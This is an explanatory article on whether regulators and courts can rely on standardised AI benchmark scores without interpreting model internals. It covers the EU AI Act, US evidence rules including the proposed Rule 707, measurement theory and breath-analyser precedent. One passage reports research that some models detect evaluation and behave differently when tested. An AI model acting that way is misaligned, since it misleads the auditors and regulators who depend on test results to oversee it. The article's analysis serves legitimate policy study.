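# Regulatory and judicial reliance on standardised AI test scores without interpreting the model

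## What it means to accept a test score as evidence about an AI system

Regulators and courts use standardised tests to settle factual questions about artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A regulator may want to know whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice before a company sells it. A judge may want to know how often a voice-comparison program makes mistakes before a jury hears its result. In both cases, someone runs the system on a fixed set of tasks, grades its answers and reports a score. But for most large modern systems, nobody, including the engineers who built them, can fully explain how the system produces its answers. People disagree about how much the score can prove without such an explanation.

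An approved test is a fixed procedure, recognised by a law, regulator, court or standards body, for scoring an AI system. The procedure covers the tasks, the running conditions, the grading and the final calculation. A score is the number or grade the test gives one version of a system under stated conditions, so an updated version has, strictly speaking, no score until someone runs the test again. Much AI testing relies on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks that let people compare models. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice of January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called automated benchmark evaluations "a common measurement instrument", but acknowledged that consistent practices for making them valid and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge".

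### Testing what nobody can explain

A large model is a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs come close to what the developers want. The developers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not write the rules that the finished model follows. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, and use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

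A tester can run a test without closing that gap. The tester sends the system an input, records the output and compares it with an answer key or a grading rule. Engineers call this black-box testing because it uses only inputs and outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare it to crash-testing a car, and compare having the model's weights to being able to inspect every component as well. They think black-box access is the least that any auditor should have, partly because it yields evidence about the model that people will use. Training data and design documents are weaker evidence about that model, since the same data or design can produce models that behave quite differently. A black-box test also works on systems that are built differently, so a regulator can keep one standard test while developers change their designs.

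Cen and Alur concede that such tests miss some things, including the developer's intentions and working practices. But they argue that an AI system's answers to an auditor's queries are sure to match its behaviour in practice, whereas staff in a hiring department can hide their real preferences from an auditor. Barez and colleagues survey research that undercuts this claim. Some models can detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently.

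The "internals" of a model are its weights and the activity they produce when the model runs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list what an auditor with full ("white-box") access can examine: the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to an answer) and the gradients (how much the result would change if one of the numbers changed slightly). Such an auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see what emerges. They classify source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test findings separately, as "outside-the-box" access. Usage varies, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), for instance, counts training data as part of white-box access. The narrower sense is more useful for legal purposes, because a company can give a regulator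 thousands of pages of documentation without disclosing anything about the internals. Even a complete copy of the weights would give the regulator only numbers that still have to be interpreted.

In practice, outsiders rarely get more than black-box access to a model. *AI Forensics* describes the typical black-box investigator as an external regulator called in after an incident, who needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to see anything deeper. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says most current third-party evaluations have black-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that outside evaluators tend to get days rather than weeks, and little technical information that they could verify. What a score can prove on its own therefore matters in practice, because the score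 is often most of what a regulator has.

### A kitchen scale and a thermometer

Reliability is how far repeated or independent runs of a test agree. A kitchen scale is reliable, for example, if five weighings of the same bag of flour agree. Lawyers often use the word to mean trustworthiness in general, which involves much more than repeatability.

A reliable scale can still be wrong, for example by reading 30 grams too heavy every time. The owner can detect this by calibrating the scale, which means comparing its reading with a weight of known mass. Someone must have checked that weight against a better one, and the better one against a national standard. Traceability is an unbroken chain of such comparisons back to a recognised standard. A measuring instrument, in the sense that matters for law, is a device or procedure whose readings people accept because someone has calibrated it, its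 error is known and someone checks its upkeep.

If a scale reads 1,000 grams, that is good evidence that the bag on it holds about a kilogram of flour, but no evidence that the flour is fresh. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular conclusion drawn from a score, so it cannot belong to the test alone. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) point out that some theorists instead treat validity as a property of the instrument. On that account, a thermometer is valid because heat causes its reading. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two accounts as compatible, but adopt the one about conclusions because they want to know what people may infer from AI benchmarks. Regulators and judges need to know much the same thing.

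A thermometer is the better example for error rates. A clinic uses one to sort people into those with a fever and those without. To learn how often it is wrong, the clinic tries it on people whose condition a doctor has already established by a better method, then counts the fevers it missed and the healthy people it flagged. These counts give two error rates, and one can be low while the other is high. A validation study likewise runs a tool on cases with known answers to estimate how often it errs.

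AI systems fit this vocabulary imperfectly. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that capabilities cannot be read directly off an instrument like length or temperature. Evaluators infer them from indirect signs, much as psychologists infer intelligence from test answers. He also notes that reliability presupposes an object that stays the same between readings, and AI systems may change in ways an observer cannot see. Calibration is also difficult. According to Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, abstract properties have no directly observable and universally agreed labels against which to check a measurement. A scale for weighing flour can be checked against a reference weight, but it is much less clear what the equivalent would be for a test of "unsafe advice".

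### From a legal question to a legal effect

This example and its figures are invented. A medical triage assistant is a chatbot that advises people whether to go to hospital, see a doctor or stay at home. A statute allows companies to sell one if it gives unsafe advice in fewer than 1% of conversations. The regulator has approved a test with 1,000 cases, and the graders find 4 unsafe answers from one company's assistant. May the company sell it?

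The legal question is whether the assistant is safe enough to sell. To make that testable, someone has to name a construct, the property the test is meant to measure. Here, the construct is the assistant's tendency to give unsafe advice. The approved test measures it using 1,000 written cases, a grading rule and a harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and limits its attempts during the test. The resulting score is 4 unsafe answers in 1,000. From this score, the regulator concludes that fewer than 1% of the assistant's conversations with the public will contain unsafe advice. The legal effect of that conclusion is permission to sell the assistant.

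Each step involves a choice that somebody could have made differently. Two competent committees could disagree about whether it is unsafe to tell a person with mild chest pain to see a doctor tomorrow, or to send a healthy person to hospital in the middle of the night, and so obtain different scores from the same transcripts. Wallach and colleagues borrow a scheme from the social sciences that keeps such choices visible. Evaluators start with a background concept that has competing meanings, narrow it to an explicit definition, develop measuring instruments from that definition, and use the instruments to produce measurements. Their example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator picks the groups, lists observable patterns such as equating a group with an animal, has people count each pattern in the system's outputs, and adds up the counts. Because the definition is explicit, people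 without technical training can contest it before it is built into the software. Doctors and patients, for example, can argue about what "unsafe" should mean.

A convenient test can also take the place of the ability it was meant to measure. A bioethicist recounted in an August 2025 article in Stuff that early evaluators of medical chatbots used licensing exams for doctors, and leading models came to score almost perfectly on them. Critics objected that the exams did not reflect the variety of real clinical work. A regulator that adopted such an exam would be measuring precisely something other than what the statute requires.

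Wallach and colleagues are mostly concerned with the route to the score. Freiesleben and Zezulka take up the route from the score to a decision, and they write its structure as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the scores of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions and I for the inference that someone wants to draw. The scores yield the inference only together with the assumptions, and different inferences need different ones. To get from the 1,000 cases to further cases of the same kind, the regulator must assume that the developer did not train the assistant on the test cases, that the cases are a random sample and that there are enough of them. To get from there to the public, it must also assume that performance holds up when the cases look different. If doctors wrote the test cases in tidy sentences and frightened people type half-sentences at three in the morning, the first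 step may be sound and the second may fail. The authors add conditions for the final step to a decision, including that the rule for acting on the score is fair across subgroups.

In their case study of ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, models did about 11% to 14% worse when researchers rebuilt the test by imitating the original method, although the models' ranking stayed the same. A buyer who only wants the better of two models could still use that ranking. But the triage statute sets an absolute limit of 1%, and a stable ranking does little to show whether an assistant meets it.

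The last link also needs a decision rule, which turns a score and its uncertainty into pass or fail. Cen and Alur compare this rule with a legal presumption. An auditor can presume that a system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, or that it does not comply until the developer proves it does. The same 4 answers in 1,000 could in principle pass under one presumption and fail under the other, though whether they would has to be calculated. Technical guidance does not always cover this step. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of governments for outside evaluators, covers how to choose and run automated tests but leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope.

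### The regulator's question and the court's

When a regulator considers the triage assistant, the score is evidence about the AI system, and the legal effect (a licence, a condition or a ban) applies to that same system. The decision concerns many future conversations, so it makes sense to ask about the average rate of unsafe advice, even though that average may hide a group of patients who fare badly.

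A court that considers an AI tool's output is usually trying to decide a question about something other than the tool. Suppose a prosecutor offers the output of a program that compares a recorded threat with a defendant's voice. The issue is who made the call. The program's output is evidence on that issue, and its score in a validation study is evidence about how far to trust the output. If the judge admits the output, the jury may consider it but remains free to disbelieve it. Relying on the score here requires an extra step, because a good average over the study's recordings has to carry over to this one recording, which may come from a bad telephone line or be in a language that the study did not include. The defence has a strong interest in challenging that step.

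### Two things that may be opaque

Like the model being tested, the test itself can include a part that nobody can explain. A multiple-choice exam needs only an answer key, but triage advice comes in free text, so someone or something has to judge whether each answer is safe. Evaluators increasingly use another language model for this, an approach called "LLM-as-a-judge". A lawyer can question doctors who found the 4 unsafe answers, but if a second model found them, the count depends on a system that may be as hard to explain as the first.

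The International Network's guide tells evaluators to check an AI grader against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests using several graders and measuring how well they agree. It also recommends keeping a log of the grader's work alongside the log of the model under test. It warns that once evaluators decide to automate grading, they come under pressure to measure properties that a machine can score instead of those they care about.

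An opaque grader is probably the easier of the two problems, because it grades transcripts that already exist, and a doctor can read a sample of them and identify its mistakes. Nobody can check the assistant's future conversations this way. In the voice-comparison case, the grading may not be opaque at all, since the people who ran the study know who spoke on each recording and need only check the program's answers against those identities.

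### Three positions

On one view, an approved test is a measuring instrument, and a regulator or court may rely on its score if the test's calibration, known error and upkeep justify it, whether or not anyone can interpret the model. On a second view, knowledge of the model's internals is necessary because two models can give identical answers in a test by different mechanisms and then behave differently outside it. On a third, intermediate view, a score can count as evidence without such knowledge, but only for a stated purpose, population and set of conditions for which someone has shown that the conclusion holds.

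## What the law already lets a test result do

A test score has legal force only when a rule gives it a consequence, and lawmakers have created four kinds. A score can help to place a system in a legal category that brings extra duties. It can contribute to a presumption of compliance, under which authorities treat a system as lawful until someone shows otherwise. It can help to make evidence admissible, so that a jury may hear it. An official can also weigh it alongside other factors when making a discretionary decision. The European Union's AI Act uses scores for classification, presumptions and discretionary decisions. Admissibility matters most in US courts, whose rule-makers have also had to consider how to treat evidence from a system that nobody can explain.

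### Classifying a model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Its developer must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Article 51 provides for assessing capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but does not require anyone to examine the model's weights.

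The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Benchmarks may suit this comparison fairly well, since rankings can be reliable even when the scores themselves are not, as with ImageNet. The Act also presumes, without any test, that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Benchmark scores are obvious evidence to include, but the Commission can reject the argument.

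Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model on its own initiative. Benchmarks and evaluations are one of seven criteria, alongside the number of weights, the training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output, the model's reach in the market and the number of registered users. The annex sets no pass mark and does not rank the criteria, so a high score supports a designation but does not compel one. A high score on the triage test brings permission to sell, but designation brings burdens, so a developer that wants to avoid it has a reason to prefer a low score.

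### Presuming that a system complies

Article 40 covers harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. This presumption applies to general-purpose models and to "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in some regulated products and AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring. The triage assistant would probably be high-risk, because the Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems.

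If a harmonised standard adopted the invented test of 1,000 cases with its 1% limit, an assistant that passed and met the rest of the standard would get the presumption without anyone interpreting its weights. An authority could still rebut the presumption, for example with a sample of real conversations that contained far more unsafe advice. The presumption would also apply only to the requirements that the standard covered, so meeting a standard for accuracy alone would not show that the assistant met the Act's separate requirements for human oversight and cybersecurity.

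A standard can require a company to plan its tests, keep records and correct the faults it finds, without setting a pass mark. The company then earns the presumption of conformity by following the procedure, whatever its score. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have divided the work on the AI Act among several standards. The first draft to reach public enquiry, in October 2025, was prEN 18286, which covers quality management, or how a company organises and checks its own work. By the end of 2025 the Commission had not yet published the reference of any harmonised standard under the Act.

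The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because progress on standards was slow. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the duties for the listed sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The presumption in Article 40 therefore has little practical effect for high-risk systems in December 2026, because the duties a company would be presumed to meet do not yet apply.

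The duties for general-purpose models already apply. Until a harmonised standard exists for them, Article 55 lets the developer of a model with systemic risk rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Following a code does not give the developer the presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards under Article 40. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

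### Informing an official's decision

Most scores under the AI Act will probably count only as evidence for an official to weigh. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and its developer must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article gives no figure, so authorities will have to judge what is appropriate. They could reasonably demand more of a triage assistant than of a program that sorts job applications.

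Under Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act, the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with organisations such as metrology (measurement science) bodies. Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions this alongside the EU directives on weighing and measuring instruments, so the comparison with a kitchen scale has some basis in the Act. But recitals are not binding, and an instruction to encourage benchmarks does not make any particular benchmark an approved test.

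Article 55 goes further for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also document this testing and deal with the risks that emerge. A developer that uses an outdated protocol may breach these duties even if the score is reassuring, while reporting an alarming score is not in itself a breach.

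The Commission can also run its own evaluation under Article 92. It may do so when the documents it has requested are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, and it may appoint independent experts. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out the detailed arrangements. The Commission can request access through an application programming interface (API), through which software sends inputs to a model and receives its outputs, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording probably covers weights, though it does not mention them. Article 92 therefore allows the Commission to examine a model's internals but does not require it to do so before reaching a conclusion.

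If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, Article 93 allows the Commission to ask the developer to take measures to reduce the risk. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A test result can therefore have serious consequences, but an official has to decide that it justifies them.

Elsewhere the Act treats access to the internals as a fallback. Some high-risk systems need approval from a notified body, an inspection organisation authorised by a member state. Annex VII gives that body access to the trained model and its relevant parameters only where necessary, and after all other reasonable means of checking conformity have proved insufficient. The legislators evidently expected tests and documents to settle most cases. They did not say how an inspector should recognise when tests are not enough, which is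 a problem if the tests fail in ways that only an examination of the internals would reveal.

### Getting a tool's output before a jury

In US federal courts, the main rule is Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert witnesses. Suppose a speech scientist wants to testify, based on the comparison program, that the voice on the threatening call is probably the defendant's. The prosecutor must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. "Reliable" here means trustworthy in general.

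A validation study is relevant to the last two requirements. A low error rate suggests that the method works, and a close match between the study's recordings and the call suggests that it works in this case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed the known or potential rate of error among the factors a judge may consider. Rule 702 does not mention a machine's internals, so a judge who is concerned about them has to treat them as a question about whether the method is reliable.

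The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that American evidence rules mostly cope with AI because experts must show that their tools are reliable (abstract reproduced in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). But he finds no rule that squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The officer is not giving an expert opinion, so it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies. The same problem arises if an officer with no knowledge of speech science runs the voice program and reads out the result.

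Rule 901(b)(9) does not fill this gap. It allows a party to authenticate an item, which means showing that it is what the party claims it is, with evidence that describes a process or system and shows "that it produces an accurate result". Although that wording resembles a requirement to validate the system, the threshold for authentication is low. The judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find that the item is genuine, and a printout can be genuine even if the program that produced it is usually wrong.

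Courts have sometimes treated the two questions as one. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review's online edition, examines federal opinions issued between January 2020 and April 2026 and finds only 19 that deal with authentication under this rule. In one, a court refused to treat a delivery truck's movement data as self-authenticating because the accompanying certificates did not address the system's accuracy. In another, an appeals court considered whether a witness had shown that an Apple AirTag tracker was accurate. The party offering the evidence had used the rule to authenticate it in only two of the 19 cases.

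The sample contains only written opinions in commercial databases, so it cannot show how often lawyers use Rule 901(b)(9) without a dispute. It does suggest that courts have rarely used the rule to test complex systems. The scholar Edward Imwinkelried has called for its repeal, arguing that the validity of a process does not belong under authentication. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts proposals for the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, agreed that the rule's reference to accuracy is misplaced but warned that repeal might cause trouble for simple devices such as electronic scales.

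### Proposed Rule 707: the 2025 version

The Advisory Committee responded to the problem of the missing expert with a new rule. Its chair, the federal judge Jesse Furman, described a concern in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2025) that machine output might be unreliable in ways "buried in the program and difficult to detect". The committee's members thought the rule against hearsay (second-hand statements) probably would not help, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a machine. Bellin's forthcoming article has "the Hearsay Solution" in its title, so this is still disputed.

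The 2025 text of Rule 707 had two sentences. The first applied when a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert. If Rule 702 would have applied to the same evidence from a witness, the court could admit it only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The second sentence exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments". The explanatory Note gave as examples a mercury thermometer, an electronic scale and a battery-operated digital thermometer. The committee's May 2025 draft had said "basic" instruments, and the version published in August changed this to "simple".

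The committee wrote the exemption to spare judges from litigation over measuring instruments that people rely on every day and that courts can presume to be reliable. It did not require a party offering a thermometer reading to explain the physics or produce a calibration certificate. For everything else, the committee expected judges to ask whether the training data represented the relevant population and whether someone had validated the process "in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". Its Note listed a lack of interpretability among the possible problems, but did not make interpretability a condition of admission.

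The committee voted 8–1 to seek public comment, with the Department of Justice opposed. By its next spring meeting it had held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Many objections concerned the boundary between simple instruments and everything else. The American Association for Justice (AAJ, 2026), which represents trial lawyers, doubted that courts could apply the exemption consistently. It saw a vast difference between a Google Maps search and a mercury thermometer, whose reading, it noted, is not machine-generated. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports the association's worry that courts might apply a stricter standard to location data and surveillance footage, which they now admit routinely. It also reports a concern that poorer litigants may be unable to afford someone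 to analyse a complex system.

Commenters also disagreed about whether a score could ever be enough on its own. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), some wanted an expert in every case, while others thought this too strict because unbiased validation tests could establish that a system was reliable. A few commenters saw no problem yet and advised the committee to wait. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, replied that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

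### The May 2026 redraft

The redraft replaces "machine-generated" evidence with evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence", and defines AI broadly as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. It includes Rule 702's four requirements in the new rule and adds a duty to give the other side reasonable notice. It drops the exemption for simple instruments, which the narrower subject may make largely unnecessary, since most people would not call a kitchen scale AI. The rule also does not cover facts that a court can judicially notice, meaning accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them.

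The largest change is that the party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain why the AI system's output is reliable. In "exceptional circumstances", the court could rely on other proof. The committee's Note gives convincing validation tests and objective studies with a low error rate as examples, but warns that a party will ordinarily be unable to meet the requirements without an expert.

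The draft Note deals separately with systems that nobody can explain. It attributes the problem to a machine that has "developed the ability to program itself", which is a loose description of training. The committee wrote that in most such cases the court should find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this by showing "through an expert how the machine got trained" and by establishing a low error rate, for example through validation studies.

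For a system that somebody could explain, good studies might replace the expert in exceptional circumstances. For an unexplained system, the Note calls for both an expert and good studies. The expert must describe how the developers trained the program, but need not say why it matched these two voices, which may be impossible. In AI auditing, such information about data and procedure is called "outside-the-box". The draft is unclear on whether an unexplained system could ever be admitted on studies alone. The rule's text seems to allow it in exceptional circumstances, but the passage on inexplicable systems refers only to proof through an expert.

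In the voice-comparison case, the prosecutor would need someone who understood the program's training, not just an officer who had operated it, and a validation study whose recordings resembled the threatening call. The Note also directs attention to whether the system keeps records, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can access it.

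Admitting the output would not settle how much weight it deserves. The expert might appear only before the judge, who decides whether to admit the evidence, and the prosecutor could then present the output to the jury without calling the expert. The committee acknowledged concern about the lack of cross-examination and suggested that judges warn jurors not to assume that a machine is right. In its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, the advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice asked the committee to consider whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence at trial with no sponsoring expert to question. This seems to be a weakness in the draft, because a validation study can satisfy the judge and still leave the defence with nobody to ask about the recording in this case.

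### Where Rule 707 stands

Neither version of Rule 707 is law. In May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment until it had consulted technical and legal specialists. It heard two expert panels in Boston on 15 October. The panel on Rule 707 had trouble separating AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts. Without a workable distinction, a judge could not tell when the rule applied. The other panel discussed deepfakes (fabricated recordings and images), which dominated N+'s account of the meeting, *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo*. Whether a recording is fake is a question of authenticity, which is separate from whether an acknowledged AI tool is accurate.

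The prospects for the rule have since worsened. On 3 November 2026, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project amid concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the definition of AI. Bellin's abstract says the 2025 proposal did not survive public comment, which is fair for that text, though the committee had not formally abandoned the idea. According to the Texas Law Review essay, the rule could not take effect before December 2029 even if the committee revives the redraft. Until then, judges can apply Rule 702 to experts and Rule 901 to authenticity, but they have no settled answer for evidence from an officer who only ran the tool.

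### Certificates and audits in state law

State legislators have considered giving legal effect to an outside body's verdict rather than directly to a test score. An early 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer sued over personal injury or property damage could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. That protection could matter more to a developer than the presumption in Article 40, which concerns compliance with the AI Act and does not by itself defeat an injured person's claim.

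A law can require an audit without giving the result any special legal effect. Under SB 813, as under Illinois's SB 315, the legal value of a verification or audit depends on whether the final text attaches a presumption or a defence to it. If a statute only orders an audit, the report is ordinary evidence. A regulator can consider it, and a party that wants a jury to see it has to satisfy the usual rules of evidence.

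| Provision | Effect of the score | Must anyone examine the internals? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 and Annex XIII | Helps to classify a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk | No | In force |
| AI Act, Article 40 | Supports a presumption of compliance if a harmonised standard includes the test | Only if the standard requires it | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
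| AI Act, Article 15 and recital 74 | Informs a judgement about appropriate accuracy | No | High-risk duties start on the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Helps to show that a developer has evaluated its model properly | No express requirement | In force |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Informs the Commission's decision | No, but the Commission may seek deeper access | In force, with an implementing regulation since 10 August 2026 |
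| Rule 702 | Helps to make expert testimony admissible | No express requirement | In force |
| Rule 901(b)(9) | Helps to authenticate a system's output | No | In force |
| Rule 707, 2025 text | Would help to make output admissible without an expert witness | No, though the Note lists lack of interpretability as a problem | Replaced by the redraft |
| Rule 707, May 2026 redraft | Would help to make output admissible, and could overcome inexplicability | No, but an expert must ordinarily explain the system or, if nobody can, its training | Draft without legal force |
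| California SB 813, early 2025 version | A certificate would have given the developer a defence | Left to the certifying organisation | Bill text only; the final wording governs |

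## The case for treating an approved test as a measuring instrument

Most of the provisions now in force let a score count without anyone examining the model's internals. Defenders of that arrangement point out that courts and regulators have long treated other devices the same way. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Courts and regulators accept readings from devices that they do not understand.
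2. A device earns this acceptance through demonstrated accuracy, known error and regular upkeep.
3. A test of an AI system can have all of these.
4. Therefore courts and regulators may accept its scores on the same terms, even if nobody can interpret the model.

In the voice-comparison case, the "device" is the AI program, and its validation study serves as a calibration check. In the triage case, the device is the approved test, and the chatbot is the object being measured. Opacity is less troubling in the object than in the instrument, since one can weigh flour without understanding its chemistry. The regulator's difficulty comes later, when it uses the score to predict how the chatbot will behave with the public.

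Statistics supports the argument up to a point. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe benchmarks as instruments for measuring predictive performance. Suppose a tester runs a model f on n cases, where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the correct answer and ℓ is a penalty, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average penalty is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and it estimates the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the model's average penalty over the whole population of cases that the sample came from. The model enters both formulas only through its outputs. The estimate is therefore as good for an unintelligible network as for a one-line rule, provided that the sample is sound and the developer did not train on it.

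Courts do accept devices they do not understand, but the comparison with AI is slightly misleading. A judge may know nothing about infrared light, but the engineers who built a breath analyser do, and the defence can hire such an engineer. No one understands a large neural network that well. The argument needs examples of things that people were right to rely on when no one could explain them.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

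In medicine, evidence that a drug works often comes before any good theory of how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked. Psychiatrists have long used lithium to stabilise mood and are still unsure why it helps.

Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Defenders of opaque diagnostic software conclude that if a regulator requires an interpretable model and it is less accurate, patients may go undiagnosed for the sake of an explanation that could be wrong. They would instead restrict each system to tasks it has been tested on, and compare it with the doctors or methods it would replace.

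*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* rejects the comparison with drugs because medicine already demands more understanding of some tools than of others. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, for instance, because those machines can fail in ways that someone has to control. This is a fair point about operators, but a radiographer mainly needs to know how the machine fails, and testing can often reveal that without a full theory of how it works. A stronger objection to the comparison seems to be that aspirin is the same molecule it was in 1950, whereas a developer may change a model every few weeks.

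### Reliability without insight

Process reliabilism, developed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply it to computer simulations. A large simulation goes through more steps than any person could follow, so if justification required checking every step, nobody could be justified in believing the result. They argue that researchers are justified if the simulation is reliable, and borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. An unreliable machine may make a good cup by luck, but a good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next one will be good too.

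Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against observations. They can check whether simulations built in different ways agree, as one team did with two models of an epidemic in Italy. They can also consider how well similar methods have worked in the past, or rely on expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own.

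Goldman's theory requires only that a process be reliable, and the person relying on it need not know that it is. Durán and Formanek also want reasons for trusting the checks, which is closer to what a court would want. But each check then needs a further check, and they admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. Metrologists agree to end their chain at a recognised standard, which AI testing mostly lacks.

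Some of this evidence is unavailable for machine learning. Nobody writes down the equations that a trained network is supposed to solve, so there is nothing to verify it against, and the case for relying on it rests mostly on validation and past performance. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and argues that high accuracy alone is not enough. His main example is a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. On more than 1,850 photographs, it scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its performance fell to about chance, which suggests that it had found some real pattern in the photographs.

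Durán denies that this justifies believing that a particular person is a criminal. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted science connects criminality with the distance between a person's eyes. He wants evidence that an algorithm fits established knowledge, and that other researchers have debated and replicated its results. So Durán, one of the main philosophical defenders of opaque algorithms, would not accept the legal argument, which requires only accuracy, known error and upkeep. He also doubts that the network would stay accurate on a larger and more varied set of photographs. If he is right, an ordinary validation study would have exposed the problem without any appeal to criminology.

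Durán also expects a system's reliability to depend on where it is used. He reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology gave accurate diagnoses and treatments for cancer patients in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the judgement of local doctors. Moving a kitchen scale to another country usually affects its accuracy less.

### How a breath analyser earns acceptance

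Breath-alcohol analysers are probably the best legal precedent for treating an approved test as a measuring instrument, because a reading over the limit can be enough to convict a driver. An official body first tests the design, a step called type approval, before anyone uses it for legal purposes. Thiel (2025), in *The European Artificial Intelligence Act and Legal Metrology*, describes the general European system for instruments such as scales and electricity meters, in which independent bodies assess the instruments before sale and public authorities then oversee their use, repair and updating. In the United States, the federal road-safety agency publishes a list of breath analysers that meet its specifications.

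Technicians then calibrate each machine at regular intervals. In New Jersey, which uses a machine called the Alcotest, a police coordinator heats solutions of known alcohol content to about 34 degrees Celsius, the usual temperature of human breath. The vapour stands in for a driver's breath, and the coordinator checks the machine's readings against the known values.

Each test includes further checks. The Alcotest normally requires at least 1.5 litres of breath, and its infrared reading must level off, which happens only when the air is coming from deep in the lungs. It measures the alcohol with both infrared light and an electrochemical fuel cell. The driver gives two breaths, and a third if the first two results do not agree closely enough.

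Breath tests also have safety margins, most of which favour the driver. The machine calculates blood alcohol as 2,100 times the alcohol in the same volume of breath, which underestimates the true level for the vast majority of people. It also drops surplus decimal places instead of rounding.

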